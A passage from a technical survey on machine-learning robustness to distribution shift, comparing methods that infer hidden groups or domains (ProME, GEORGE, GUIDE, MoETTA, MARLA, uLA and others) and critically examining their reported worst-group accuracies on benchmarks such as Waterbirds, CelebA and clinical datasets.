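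Holding examples out doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels. A twin that wasn't trained on a mislabelled landbird will confidently predict a class that differs from its label, and XRM will flag the image along with the minority-group examples. Pezeshki and colleagues note that a method called CrossSplit uses much the same signal to find labelling errors.

### ProME

JTT, GEORGE and EIIL take their groups from one model and use them to train another, whose features may be different. In ProME (2026), Wang and colleagues take the groups from the model they are training. They first train it briefly in the ordinary way, using a classifier that compares an image's features $\phi(x)$ with a prototype $\mu_c$ for each class, which is the average of that class's features scaled to length 1. An example's prototype margin is

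$$s = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{\text{own class}}) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{\text{other class}})$$

If a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.3 to the waterbird prototype and 0.5 to the landbird prototype, its margin is −0.2. A typical waterbird on water might have similarities of 0.8 and 0.1, for a margin of 0.7.

ProME then splits the training set at the median margin and treats the halves as two domains. It minimizes the average of their losses plus two penalties, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the two losses. With two domains, the average loss plus the square root of this variance equals the larger of the two losses, so the variance term directly penalizes the gap between them.

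The method assumes, much as JTT does, that examples that conflict with the spurious feature have the lowest margins after brief training. Even if this holds perfectly, splitting at the median margin gives coarse groups. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images (5%) have an unusual background, so they can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half. Wang and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.74 for the split on the training set, close to the maximum of 0.76 for a median split here. That accuracy implies that about 96% of the 240 images were in the low-margin half.

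The last stage uses group labels. Wang and colleagues save several versions of the network during training, freeze each one, and replace its classifier with a logistic regression fitted to the validation set, giving each recorded group equal weight. They keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the same set.

ProME reached an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for GSR, the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. GSR reweights examples by their estimated influence before refitting the last layer. Most of the improvement comes from CivilComments (78.7% against 71.7%), while the gain on Waterbirds is 0.2 points. The figures for earlier methods come from their original papers, so training procedures also differ.

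Wang and colleagues' own controlled tests suggest that the inferred groups contribute little to the final result. Each variant in the table below changes one part of the method and is tested on Waterbirds.

| Variant | Worst-group accuracy before refit | After refit |
|---|---|---|
| ProME | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss instead of margin | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
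| Split taken from a separate, frozen model | 69.0% | 90.6% |

The refit reduces the spread among the variants from 12 points to 1.3, which is within the variation between runs, and the full method then scores lowest. In a shortened experiment on CivilComments, the refit reduced the spread from 10 points to 0.3. Deep feature reweighting, which refits the classifier of an ordinary network, already reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 93.1% for ProME.

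The refit's results also depend on which images it uses. With the same ProME features, fitting the classifier to group-balanced training images gave 73.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.5% for validation images. The network has already learned from the few waterbirds on land in the training set, while the validation set has more than twice as many, all new to the network.

### How well do inferred groups match recorded ones?

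Researchers can check inferred groups against the recorded groups in benchmarks. The table compares several methods. The JTT row for both small groups and the ProME row are calculated from published figures. GEORGE's precision counts only images of the same class.

| Method | Recorded group | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Waterbirds on land | 88% | 19% |
| GEORGE | Waterbirds on land | 91% | 19% |
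| JTT | Both small Waterbirds groups | 49% | 46% |
| Perturbation sensitivity | Both small Waterbirds groups | 70% | 37% |
| ProME, low-margin half | Both small Waterbirds groups | 96% | 10% |
| JTT | Blond men in CelebA | 95% | 9% |
| GEORGE | Blond men in CelebA | 88% | 14% |
| GEORGE with BiT features | Blond men in CelebA | 68% | 93% |

The perturbation row comes from *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), which flags examples by how sensitive they are to perturbation once training has converged. It flagged 462 Waterbirds images, 169 of them from the two small groups. Because the flags matched the groups imperfectly, rebalancing with them gave 80.8% worst-group accuracy, about five points below the 85.8% from rebalancing with the true groups.

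Imprecise group labels have done more harm in other tests. GEORGE's accuracy on CelebA rose by over 30 points when the precision of its inferred groups went from 14% to 93%, even though recall fell. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions behind each prediction. In the worst case, only 20% of SpRAy's labels for minority groups were correct, and correction methods usually worked less well with its labels than with the true ones.

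Inferring groups that closely match the true ones isn't always enough. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with a colour and a patch, even the true majority and minority groups couldn't reveal the patch.

Inferred groups can also give a rough estimate of worst-group accuracy when there are no group labels to measure it. For an ordinary Waterbirds model with 97.3% average accuracy, Sohoni and colleagues found 76.8% accuracy on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst recorded group, so the estimate showed a serious problem but understated it. On CelebA, where the true worst-group accuracy was 40.3%, the estimate was too high with the ordinary model's features (56.7%) and too low with BiT's (33.9%).

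Sometimes the inferred groups don't match the recorded ones because the recorded groups are incomplete. In ISIC, a collection of skin images, about half of the benign images show a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also found a cluster of patch-free benign images, mostly from patients who had needed a biopsy, that wasn't a group in the original annotations. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign images were limited to this group. Training on the clusters only raised the latter to 0.876.

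## How does adaptation work when the data mix unknown domains?

Adaptation has an advantage over the training methods described so far, because the developer has unlabelled examples from the place of use. When the data mix unknown domains, most adaptation methods cluster the examples by style, such as staining or lighting, and treat each cluster as a domain. But clustering by style doesn't show how common each class is in each domain, and without that information, aligning the features of two datasets can match the wrong classes.

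The unknown domains can be in different places:

- In the source, when a labelled training set comes from many sites and nobody recorded which example came from which.
- In the target, when a hospital group supplies unlabelled slides from all its hospitals in one folder.
- In a stream, when examples from different domains arrive singly or in small batches and the model must adapt while making predictions.

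### When alignment matches the wrong classes

CORAL and domain-adversarial training make source and target features similar without using class labels from the target. Suppose half the slides in a source dataset show tumours. The unlabelled target has 100 slides from hospital A, 80 of them with tumours, and 100 from hospital B, 20 of them with tumours. The table shows three ways a network could match the target slides to the source classes.

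| Target slides | Number | By diagnosis | By hospital | By hospital, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tumour | 80 | Tumour | Tumour | Healthy |
| A, healthy | 20 | Healthy | Tumour | Healthy |
| B, tumour | 20 | Tumour | Healthy | Tumour |
| B, healthy | 80 | Healthy | Healthy | Tumour |
| Slides matched to "tumour" | | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 80% | 20% |

Each of the three matchings pairs half the target data with the source tumours, so each can align the pooled features perfectly. If the hospitals stain their slides very differently, a network may separate the slides more easily by hospital than by diagnosis.

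Knowing which hospital each slide came from isn't enough to fix this. Aligning hospital A's slides with the source separately would match 50 of them to tumours, but 80 show tumours, so at least 30 would be misclassified. At least 30 of hospital B's slides would be misclassified too, so accuracy could not exceed 70%.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proved a general version of this result for two classes, and Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number:

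$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{D_Y} - \sqrt{D_Z}\right)^2 \quad \text{if } D_Y \ge D_Z$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the source and target errors. The Jensen–Shannon divergences $D_Y$ and $D_Z$ measure how much the class proportions and the features, respectively, differ between source and target. Better alignment lowers $D_Z$, which raises the minimum total error. For hospital A, the formula gives a minimum below 4%. This is much weaker than the 30% from counting slides, but the formula also applies when alignment is imperfect.

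Tachet des Combes and colleagues correct for the difference by reweighting the source classes before aligning, and estimate the weights without target labels. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of each class and predicts "tumour" for 74% of hospital A's slides. If the true share of tumours is $s$, then $0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.74$, so $s = 0.8$. Each class makes up half of the source data, so source tumours get a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and healthy slides get $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$.

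This estimate assumes that each class has the same feature distribution in the source and the target. It also doesn't help in the pooled example, where the source and target have the same overall tumour share, so both weights are 1 and matching by hospital still looks perfect.

### Finding domains by style

To find domains, a developer needs features that capture an image's style but carry little information about its class. One choice is the mean and standard deviation of each feature map, the grid of values that one filter of a network produces across an image. These statistics discard where things are in the image but keep much of its colour, contrast and texture.

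In *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting*, Chen, Xia and Wang (2026) use such statistics to find domains within a single labelled source of crowd photographs. They cluster repeatedly during training, while the features are still changing, so noise could move an image from one cluster to another. To make the clusters more stable, they first gather similar images into small groups and then cluster the groups' centres.

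A developer can use the clusters for conditioning, which gives the classifier information about an example's cluster as an extra input, or for alignment, which matches features one cluster at a time. Conditioning tolerates clustering errors better because the classifier can learn to ignore an uninformative input, whereas alignment matches features even when the cluster is wrong.

Researchers check clusters against recorded domains using normalized mutual information (NMI):

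$$\text{NMI}(U,V) = \frac{2\,I(U,V)}{H(U)+H(V)}$$

$I$ is the information that the clusters $U$ and domains $V$ share, and $H$ is entropy. NMI is 0 if the clusters carry no information about the domains and 1 if the two match exactly. NMI can be below 1 even when no cluster mixes domains. For example, if eight equal clusters split each of four equal domains in half, the NMI is $2 \times 2/(3+2) = 0.8$.

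### Diffusion features

Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *What's in a Latent?*, looked for domains in the features of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Their method, GUIDE, addresses unknown domains in the source, and its training uses no images from the target:

1. Pass every training image through a frozen diffusion model and record the activations of one internal layer.
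2. Cluster these features with k-means, and represent each image by the centre of its cluster.
3. Translate the centres into the feature space of an ordinary image network, using a regression that predicts the network's average features for each cluster. Refit the regression from time to time, as the network changes.
4. Train the classifier on each image's ordinary features together with its translated centre.
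5. For a new image, find the nearest centre and use that in the same way.

The table compares two diffusion models, DiT and Stable Diffusion 2.1, with other pretrained networks on PACS and TerraIncognita. The domains in PACS are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, while those in TerraIncognita are wildlife cameras at different locations. Accuracy is measured on a domain that was absent from training.

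| Source of clusters | PACS: domain NMI | PACS: class NMI | PACS: accuracy | TerraIncognita: domain NMI | TerraIncognita: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | | | 83.8% | | 47.0% |
| DiT | 0.85 | 0.08 | 87.1% | 0.22 | 48.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 86.9% | 0.55 | 51.3% |
| MAE | 0.71 | 0.11 | 84.6% | 0.21 | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 84.8% | 0.25 | 49.8% |
| DINOv2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 84.9% | 0.01 | 48.4% |
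| CLIP | 0.54 | 0.05 | 84.7% | 0.01 | 47.4% |

On both datasets, the features that separated domains best also gave the highest accuracy. Otherwise the relation is loose. On TerraIncognita, DiT and MAE had almost the same domain NMI but differed by 2 points in accuracy. Thomas and Ghadiyaram suggest that diffusion features separate domains well because their training objective ignores class labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because MAE and DINOv2 also train without class labels. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

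The best features also depend on the dataset. DINOv2 features hardly separated the wildlife cameras, but in *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026), clusters of DINOv2 features corresponded closely to where the images in GWHD, a collection of wheat photographs, were taken.

Average accuracy over five datasets was 63.7% for ERM, 65.6% for GUIDE with DiT and 65.9% for GUIDE with Stable Diffusion. The headline figure of 66.3% comes from taking the better of the two GUIDE results for each dataset. CORAL, which used the true domain labels, averaged 64.5%.

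These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Thomas and Ghadiyaram report results for the number of clusters that gave the best test accuracy on each domain. They tried one, three and five times the number of classes, up to a limit of 200. DomainNet has over 300 classes, so the limit left 200 as the only option. Its gain of 1.8 points is therefore better evidence that the clusters themselves help.

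### Mixed targets

*Open Compound Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) studies targets that mix several domains without labels. "Open" means that the model must also handle domains absent from the target data. The method adapts first to the target examples closest to the source, then to more distant ones, without dividing the target into domains.

Later methods divide the mixed target data into clusters. *Discover, Hallucinate, and Adapt* (2021) clusters the target images by style, translates the labelled source images into each style, and aligns each cluster with the source separately. The survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) describes another method that gives each cluster its own normalization parameters. *ML-BPM* (2022) trains a separate teacher model for each cluster, because adapting to one part of the target can hinder adaptation to a dissimilar part.

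Clustering could separate hospitals A and B by their staining, but it wouldn't reveal that they have different shares of tumours. Aligning each cluster's features with an unweighted source would therefore still cause the 30% error above. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024) also argue in *SCMix* that splitting the target into separate tasks underestimates how much it varies, so they instead create training images that mix styles.

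Xu, Wang and Ling (2023), in *Class Overwhelms*, argue that domain labels aren't directly necessary if each target class is aligned with the same class in the source. They prove that the source error and the average target error are close if the classifier is accurate on every source class and treats each class alike in the source and in every target domain. The result holds even when class proportions differ across domains.

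The difficulty is that the target has no class labels. Xu and colleagues use the model's own predictions in their place, giving uncertain predictions a softer label, and train a domain classifier with a separate output for each class. They also restyle the source features to resemble target images:

$$z' = \sigma_t\,\frac{z - \mu_s}{\sigma_s} + \mu_t$$

This replaces the mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of a source image's feature map with those of a target image, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$. The source image keeps its content and its true class label. The table shows average target accuracy on three sets of object images.

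| Method | Target domain labels | Office-31 | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | No | 68.4% | 46.4% | 20.1% |
| CGCT | No | 88.2% | 66.5% | 32.3% |
| CGCT with domain labels | Yes | 88.8% | 69.8% | 34.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | No | 89.6% | 71.1% | 34.5% |

Domain labels improved the accuracy of CGCT, an earlier method, by 0.6 to 3.3 points, and aligning by class made up for not having them. Differences in class proportions between domains did more harm than missing domain labels. On a version of Office-Home with very different class proportions in each domain, accuracy was 46.7% without adaptation, 50.1% with domain-adversarial training and 65.9% with Xu and colleagues' method. Giving the domain classifier in their method the true target classes raised accuracy to 98.5%. That isn't a realistic goal, because it uses the labels the method is supposed to predict,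 but it suggests that wrong predicted classes cause most of the remaining error.

### Streams that mix domains

Methods that adapt a network during use usually make small changes to it that increase its confidence in its predictions. Tent, for example, adjusts only the scale and shift in the normalization layers. This can work well when all the examples come from one domain, but different domains may require different changes.

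Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoETTA*, adapted a network separately to 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise and blur, and compared the resulting changes to the network. The cosine similarity between these changes averaged 0.69, where 1 means the same direction, and one corruption's change had almost no similarity to some others. *MoETTA* also cites a strong earlier method whose accuracy fell from 71.3% to 65.9% when the corruptions arrived mixed.

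One method keeps several sets of normalization adjustments, called experts. In each layer, a small router chooses one expert for each image and adds that expert's adjustments to the original parameters. Training the router and experts requires no domain or class labels, and it includes a penalty for sending every image to the same expert.

On the mixed corruptions, accuracy was 55.5% without adaptation, 63.2% with Tent, 66.2% with the best earlier method and 67.2% with MoETTA. MoETTA's lead over the best earlier method grew to 2.1 points when Fan and colleagues added sketches, artworks and difficult photographs to the stream.

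MoETTA's accuracy on the mixed corruptions fell to 26.3% without the penalty, to 28.7% when the router sent each whole batch to one expert, and to 22.4% with no experts. A single set of adjustments can work, since Tent uses one and reached 63.2%, so the 22.4% probably means that the rest of MoETTA's recipe is unstable without experts.

Adapting to each image separately also avoids relying on the order of the stream. In *Dance Across Shifts* (2026), a method that does this had an error rate of 44.6% on shuffled corruptions, compared with 50.7% for the best earlier method. Methods that expect neighbouring examples to be similar, such as CoTTA, did very badly in the same test. But CoTTA improved on no adaptation by 5 points in Fan and colleagues' experiments, so how well such methods work depends on the set-up.

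Small batches make the problem harder. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tests five standard methods on a mixed stream in batches of two, and three of them have error rates above 96%. Adapting small added layers instead of the normalization layers lowered one of these error rates from 96.3% to 76.7%, but left Tent's at 98.6%.

### MEDRO and the labels it needs

A mixture of experts can also have one classifier per recorded domain. Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a NeurIPS paper, extend Group DRO in this way. In their method, MEDRO, $m$ classifiers share one feature extractor, and $R_{ij}$ is the loss of classifier $i$ on domain $j$. The objective is equivalent to

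$$\min_\theta \left[\sum_{i=1}^m R_{ii} + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{ij}\right]$$

The sum keeps each classifier's loss low on its own domain, and the maximum penalizes the highest loss from sending a domain's examples to any classifier, including the wrong one. Suppose two classifiers have losses of 0.2 and 0.3 on their own domains, and 1.0 and 0.8 on each other's. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the objective is $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 1.0$.

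MEDRO needs a domain or group label for every training example, but it needs none at prediction time because it can average its classifiers' outputs. It can instead weight the outputs with a learned gate, which Jeong and colleagues train on validation data that also have domain or group labels.

On eight datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 67.4% for Group DRO, 69.5% for MEDRO with averaging and 70.0% for MEDRO with the gate. Giving Group DRO several classifiers raised its average only to 67.8%, so most of the gain comes from the new objective. But simple reweighting by group averaged 68.7%, so MEDRO's advantage over the best simple method is small.

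### AutoAdapt

For language models, McGiff, Mekaoui and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAdapt*, look for domains in 509,174 training instructions from eight public datasets. They compare three ways of finding them:

- K-means clustering of text embeddings, which gives 17 domains.
- BERTopic, a topic-modelling tool, which finds 107 topics that they merge into 24.
- A classifier that assigns each instruction to one of those 24 topics by judging whether the text is about it.

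One method trains a LoRA adapter for each domain, which is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model (here Mistral-7B). It sends each new instruction to the adapter whose domain has the average embedding most similar to the instruction's, so it needs no domain labels in training or use.

The specialized adapters performed about as well as a single adapter trained on all the data. GPT-4o chose their answers over the single adapter's in 50.5%, 50.2% and 46.9% of cases for the three methods. Results on 14 benchmarks were also similar overall, though slightly worse for BERTopic, and varied a lot by task. The table shows some of the differences from the single adapter, in percentage points.

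| Benchmark | K-means | BERTopic | Topic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +2.5 | +4.0 | +0.9 |
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | +0.7 | +4.0 | +5.2 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | −7.3 | −4.3 | −4.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −7.8 | −13.7 | −8.5 |

Clustering by topic probably hurts performance on MultiNLI because its sentence pairs cover many topics but always pose the same task. The pairs are split among several adapters, so each adapter trains on only part of the relevant data. McGiff and colleagues suggest also clustering by the task in each instruction.

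The main benefit is that updates require less training. After adding new programming data, the researchers retrained only the coding adapter. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, its answers won 85 times, lost 76 times and tied 38 times against those of a fully retrained single adapter. The researchers also added a legal adapter, whose answers won 129 of 200 comparisons against the old single adapter. But the legal adapter predicted held-out legal text less well (perplexity of 12.0 against 9.9, where lower is better), so the evidence that it improved the system is mixed.

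### How many clusters?

If there are too few clusters, different domains stay pooled, and alignment can again match slides by hospital. If there are too many, each cluster has little data, and the clusters may begin to reflect class instead of style. Aligning a cluster that contains only tumours with a source that is half tumours would misclassify at least half of the cluster.

The usual statistics give little guidance on how many clusters to use. *SemiAdapt-Instruct* (McGiff, Mekaoui and colleagues, 2026), another paper on the same approach, explains that the 17 clusters were chosen because adding more no longer made them much tighter. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are well separated, also peaked at 17, but only at 0.029. Another index was best at 14, the smallest number tested with either score.

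*SemiAdapt-Instruct* defends the clusters by noting that the system routed 95.0% of test instructions to the correct cluster. But k-means assigns each example to the nearest centre, so routing by nearest centre should almost always reproduce that assignment, whether or not the clusters are meaningful. The topic classifier's domains had the lowest routing accuracy, 64.4%, but the best overall benchmark results in *AutoAdapt*.

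The same paper also compared 107 BERTopic topics with the merged 24. With every instruction sent to its correct adapter, the 24 topics scored 0.003 above a single adapter on word overlap with reference answers, while the 107 scored 0.006 below it. But GPT-4o preferred the specialized adapters more often with 107 topics (48.5% of comparisons) than with 24 (43.0%).

The number of clusters or experts that gives the best predictions also needn't equal the number of recorded domains. PACS has four domains, but GUIDE's candidates were 7, 21 and 35 clusters, and one of GUIDE's diffusion models put light and dark pencil sketches in separate clusters. MoETTA worked best with 9 experts for 15 corruptions, although accuracy was similar over a range of numbers. Fan and colleagues found the best number by comparing accuracies, which requires class labels for the stream, and a developer adapting to an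 unlabelled target doesn't have them.

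## Do these methods work without group labels for tuning?

Some methods still work without group labels for tuning, but others lose most or all of their advantage over ordinary training. Even methods that train without group labels have settings to tune, such as how long to train a first model and how much weight to give the examples it gets wrong. Researchers usually choose the settings that give the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and measuring that accuracy requires group labels.

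### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice (JTT) in this way. Gourabathina and colleagues report results for JTT tuned by worst-class accuracy instead. This is the model's accuracy on its worst class, so computing it requires only class labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM, original paper | JTT, original paper | ERM, no group labels | JTT, no group labels |
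|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 48.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 63.2 | 51.0 |

In the two JTT columns, the higher figures come from the original paper and the lower ones from a different codebase, so the fall from 86.7% to 71.2% on Waterbirds reflects both the loss of the labels and every other difference between the two. Those other differences can have a large effect. For Group DRO on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues list 91.4%, whereas *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists 78.6%, a figure from Yang and colleagues' rerun.

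It is safer to compare each JTT figure with the ERM figure from the same source. In the original paper, JTT beats ERM on all four datasets, by 5 to 34 points. When tuned without group labels, JTT is 2 points better than ERM on Waterbirds, which is within the variation between runs, and worse on the other three datasets.

### MARLA

Gourabathina and colleagues, most of them at MIT, also propose a method that is meant to work without group labels even in tuning. They call it MARLA, for misclassification-aware rank-limited adaptation:

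1. Train an ordinary model on 80% of the training data.
2. Run it on the other 20%, and give each example a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class.
3. Compute the covariance of the model's features with these weights, and keep the $k$ directions along which the features vary most.
4. Freeze the model and learn a correction to its outputs that uses only those directions, with the same weights on the examples.

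If $f(x)$ is the original output and $e(x)$ the features, the new output is

$$f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top e(x)$$

where the columns of $V_k$ are the chosen directions and $A$ is the only part that the method trains.

With $\gamma = 8$, close to the values used for Waterbirds, an image whose correct class gets a probability of 10% counts about 900 times as much as one whose correct class gets 95%. With $k = 16$ and two classes, $A$ has 32 entries, while refitting the whole final layer of a ResNet-50 would change more than 4,000 parameters.

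Restricting the correction to a few directions seems to matter. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.1% with MARLA and 82.0% with a correction that could change the whole layer. It was 76.6% with the leading directions of the unweighted covariance and 64.7% with random directions. But on the MIMIC-IV health records, both of these choices of directions came within 1.3 points of MARLA.

MARLA shares JTT's main weakness, because a mislabelled example also gets a low probability and therefore a high weight. It also can't help if the frozen features lack the information needed to recognize the neglected group.

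### How much do the labels add in matched runs?

Gourabathina and colleagues compare methods in three settings. With no knowledge of the groups, they tune by worst-class accuracy. With partial knowledge, they tune by worst-group accuracy over groups defined by a single attribute. With complete knowledge, they use all the groups. The no-knowledge and complete-knowledge settings share training runs and differ only in which run the criterion selects, so the comparison between them is fair for methods the researchers reran in both.

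The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. GRACE is a registry of patients with heart attacks and related conditions, and the model predicts which patients will die in hospital. AFR, or automatic feature reweighting, refits a model's last layer with more weight on examples the model predicts poorly.

| Method | CheXpert, none | CheXpert, complete | MIMIC-IV, none | MIMIC-IV, complete | GRACE, none | GRACE, complete |
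|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7 | 41.7 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| CVaR | 50.2 | 50.2 | 38.3 | 76.2 | 88.7 | 88.9 |
| JTT | 60.4 | 60.4 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 67.2 | 90.2 |
| AFR | – | – | 74.2 | 75.3 | 52.7 | 87.6 |
| MARLA | 75.3 | 75.2 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 94.2 | 95.0 |

Using group labels for tuning made no difference to JTT on CheXpert but improved it by 23 points on GRACE. MARLA gained at most 2.2 points from them on any of the study's seven datasets.

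The large gaps probably come partly from how the study defines the groups. On GRACE, the groups combine age and sex but don't include the outcome. Only 3.9% of the test patients died, so a model that predicts survival for everyone is 96% accurate and also scores well in each group. Its worst-class accuracy is zero, however, because it misses every death. Tuning without group labels may therefore have picked versions of JTT and AFR that predict death more often, which lowers their worst-group accuracy but might make them more useful to a doctor. CVaR's gap on MIMIC-IV may have the same explanation. About 80% of those patients were not readmitted within 30 days, and tuning with group labels raised CVaR's average accuracy from 54.8% to 80.0%. The CheXpert groups don't have this problem because they include the diagnosis.

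Additional measurements on GRACE confirm that high scores on it can mislead. ERM detected about 2% of deaths, while MARLA detected 78%. But in the same analysis, MARLA's worst-group accuracy was 81.6%, not 94.2%, and JTT's was 92.5%, not 67.2%. The two sets of figures differ so much that GRACE is weak evidence for or against any of these methods.

In the no-knowledge setting, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. Some of this may depend on which values of $\gamma$ the researchers tried, which were only 7.5 and 8.5 for Waterbirds and 500, 1,000 and 5,000 for CivilComments. They say the distribution of the misclassification scores $1-p_i$ guided these ranges, which would require no group labels, but it is hard to see how that alone could narrow the choice to 7.5 and 8.5. The choice of values probably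 had a small effect, since accuracy varied by less than 3 points over the ranges they tested.

### Omitted groups

Partial knowledge can be worse than it sounds, because a developer who protects the known groups may sacrifice one that has no labels. Suppose there are three equally common groups and only two possible models, with these losses:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
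| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

ERM selects model 1, and so does Group DRO if all three groups have labels. If only A and B have labels, Group DRO selects model 2, whose loss on C is four times that of model 1.

Gourabathina and colleagues prove a general proposition about such cases. Whenever there are at least two groups, there is at least one whose omission from Group DRO has one of these results:

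- The ERM model is also an optimal solution for the remaining groups.
- Some optimal solution for the remaining groups has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

The proof starts from the fact that ERM minimizes average loss, so any model with different group losses must do worse than ERM on at least one group. Suppose Group DRO with all the labels gives such a model, and we then remove the labels of a group where it does worse than ERM. If the worst loss on the remaining groups can't fall, the model is still optimal and does worse than ERM on the omitted group. If it can fall, the new solution must be at least as bad on the omitted group as the old one, because otherwise it would have been the better solution with all the labels too. When Group DRO with all the labels gives the ERM model itself, a similar argument works for the group where ERM's loss is lowest.

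The proposition doesn't show that omitting a group usually harms it, or even that a harmful omission always exists. In the example, omitting A leads to model 1, which satisfies the first condition and harms no group. If a single model had the lowest loss on every group, ERM and Group DRO would both select it whichever labels were missing. The proposition also gives no estimate of the size of the harm, and it assumes exact minimization of the true losses, which training a network doesn't achieve.

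In simulations with 12 combinations of group sizes and numbers, Group DRO's accuracy on the unlabelled group was 6 to 40 points below ERM's. But the researchers gave that group no weight in Group DRO's training. In practice, people in an overlooked group usually also belong to a known one, so they still get some weight. MARLA beat ERM on the unlabelled group in 10 of the 12 simulations and did worse in the other two, when that group was smallest.

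### Tuning on one known attribute

The partial-knowledge experiments on real data are closer to practice. For example, Gourabathina and colleagues tuned on race in CheXpert and tested on every combination of race, gender and diagnosis. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, and its last column gives the best result among more than ten other methods.

| Dataset | Known attribute | ERM | JTT | AFR | MARLA | Best other method |
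|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Age | 91.1 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 91.7 |
| GRACE | Sex | 93.3 | 90.2 | 87.6 | 95.0 | 93.6 |
| MIMIC-IV | Race | 72.1 | 72.0 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 77.7 |
| MIMIC-IV | Gender | 72.1 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 79.1 | 77.7 |
| CheXpert | Race | 41.7 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 73.4 | 75.8 |
| CheXpert | Gender | 41.7 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| CivilComments | Black | 48.0 | 57.8 | 38.1 | 66.1 | 67.0 |
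| CivilComments | LGBTQ | 48.0 | 57.7 | 38.4 | 66.8 | 64.4 |
| CivilComments | Muslim | 48.0 | 57.6 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 64.1 |

MARLA scored highest in six of the nine cases. On GRACE, ERM beat 13 of the 15 other methods whichever attribute was known, though the measure used there gives higher scores to models that rarely predict death. ERM also beat AFR by about 10 points on CivilComments, where the groups do include the class. But JTT beat ERM by about 10 points on CivilComments and 17 on CheXpert, so these methods can still help when labels are partial.

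For MARLA, one known attribute was hardly better than none. It scored 75.3% on CheXpert after tuning by worst-class accuracy, and about 73% after tuning on race or gender. On MIMIC-IV, the known attribute raised its score by less than a point. (The CivilComments results don't allow this comparison, because even ERM's score differs by 15 points between the two settings.)

### Combinations missing from the data

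Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, argue that methods advertised as needing no group labels still depend on group information. The methods use it for tuning, and they also assume that every combination of class and spurious attribute appears in the training data. If the training data had no waterbirds on land, JTT's first model couldn't misclassify any, so JTT would have none to upweight.

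The experiment used photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The model had to recognize an object's shape, but in training each shape appeared in only some of the six colours. The test set had every combination of shape and colour in equal numbers. The table shows average accuracy over all combinations, in percent.

| Colours per shape in training | Combinations seen in training | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | uLA |
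|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 59.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 48.9 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 67 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 91.1 |
| 5 | 83 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 98.1 |

A model that recognized every familiar combination and no new one would score the share in the second column. ERM, JTT and Group DRO scored close to that share, even though Group DRO used the true colour labels. Those labels couldn't help with tuning either, because the validation set lacked the same combinations as the training set.

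The last column is the researchers' own method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA). It starts with a network pretrained without class labels, usually on the training images themselves. A simple classifier fitted to this network's frozen features predicts the class, and its prediction $\hat y_{\text{bias}}$ stands in for the missing spurious attribute. The final network, with output $h(x)_y$ for class $y$, trains on the probabilities

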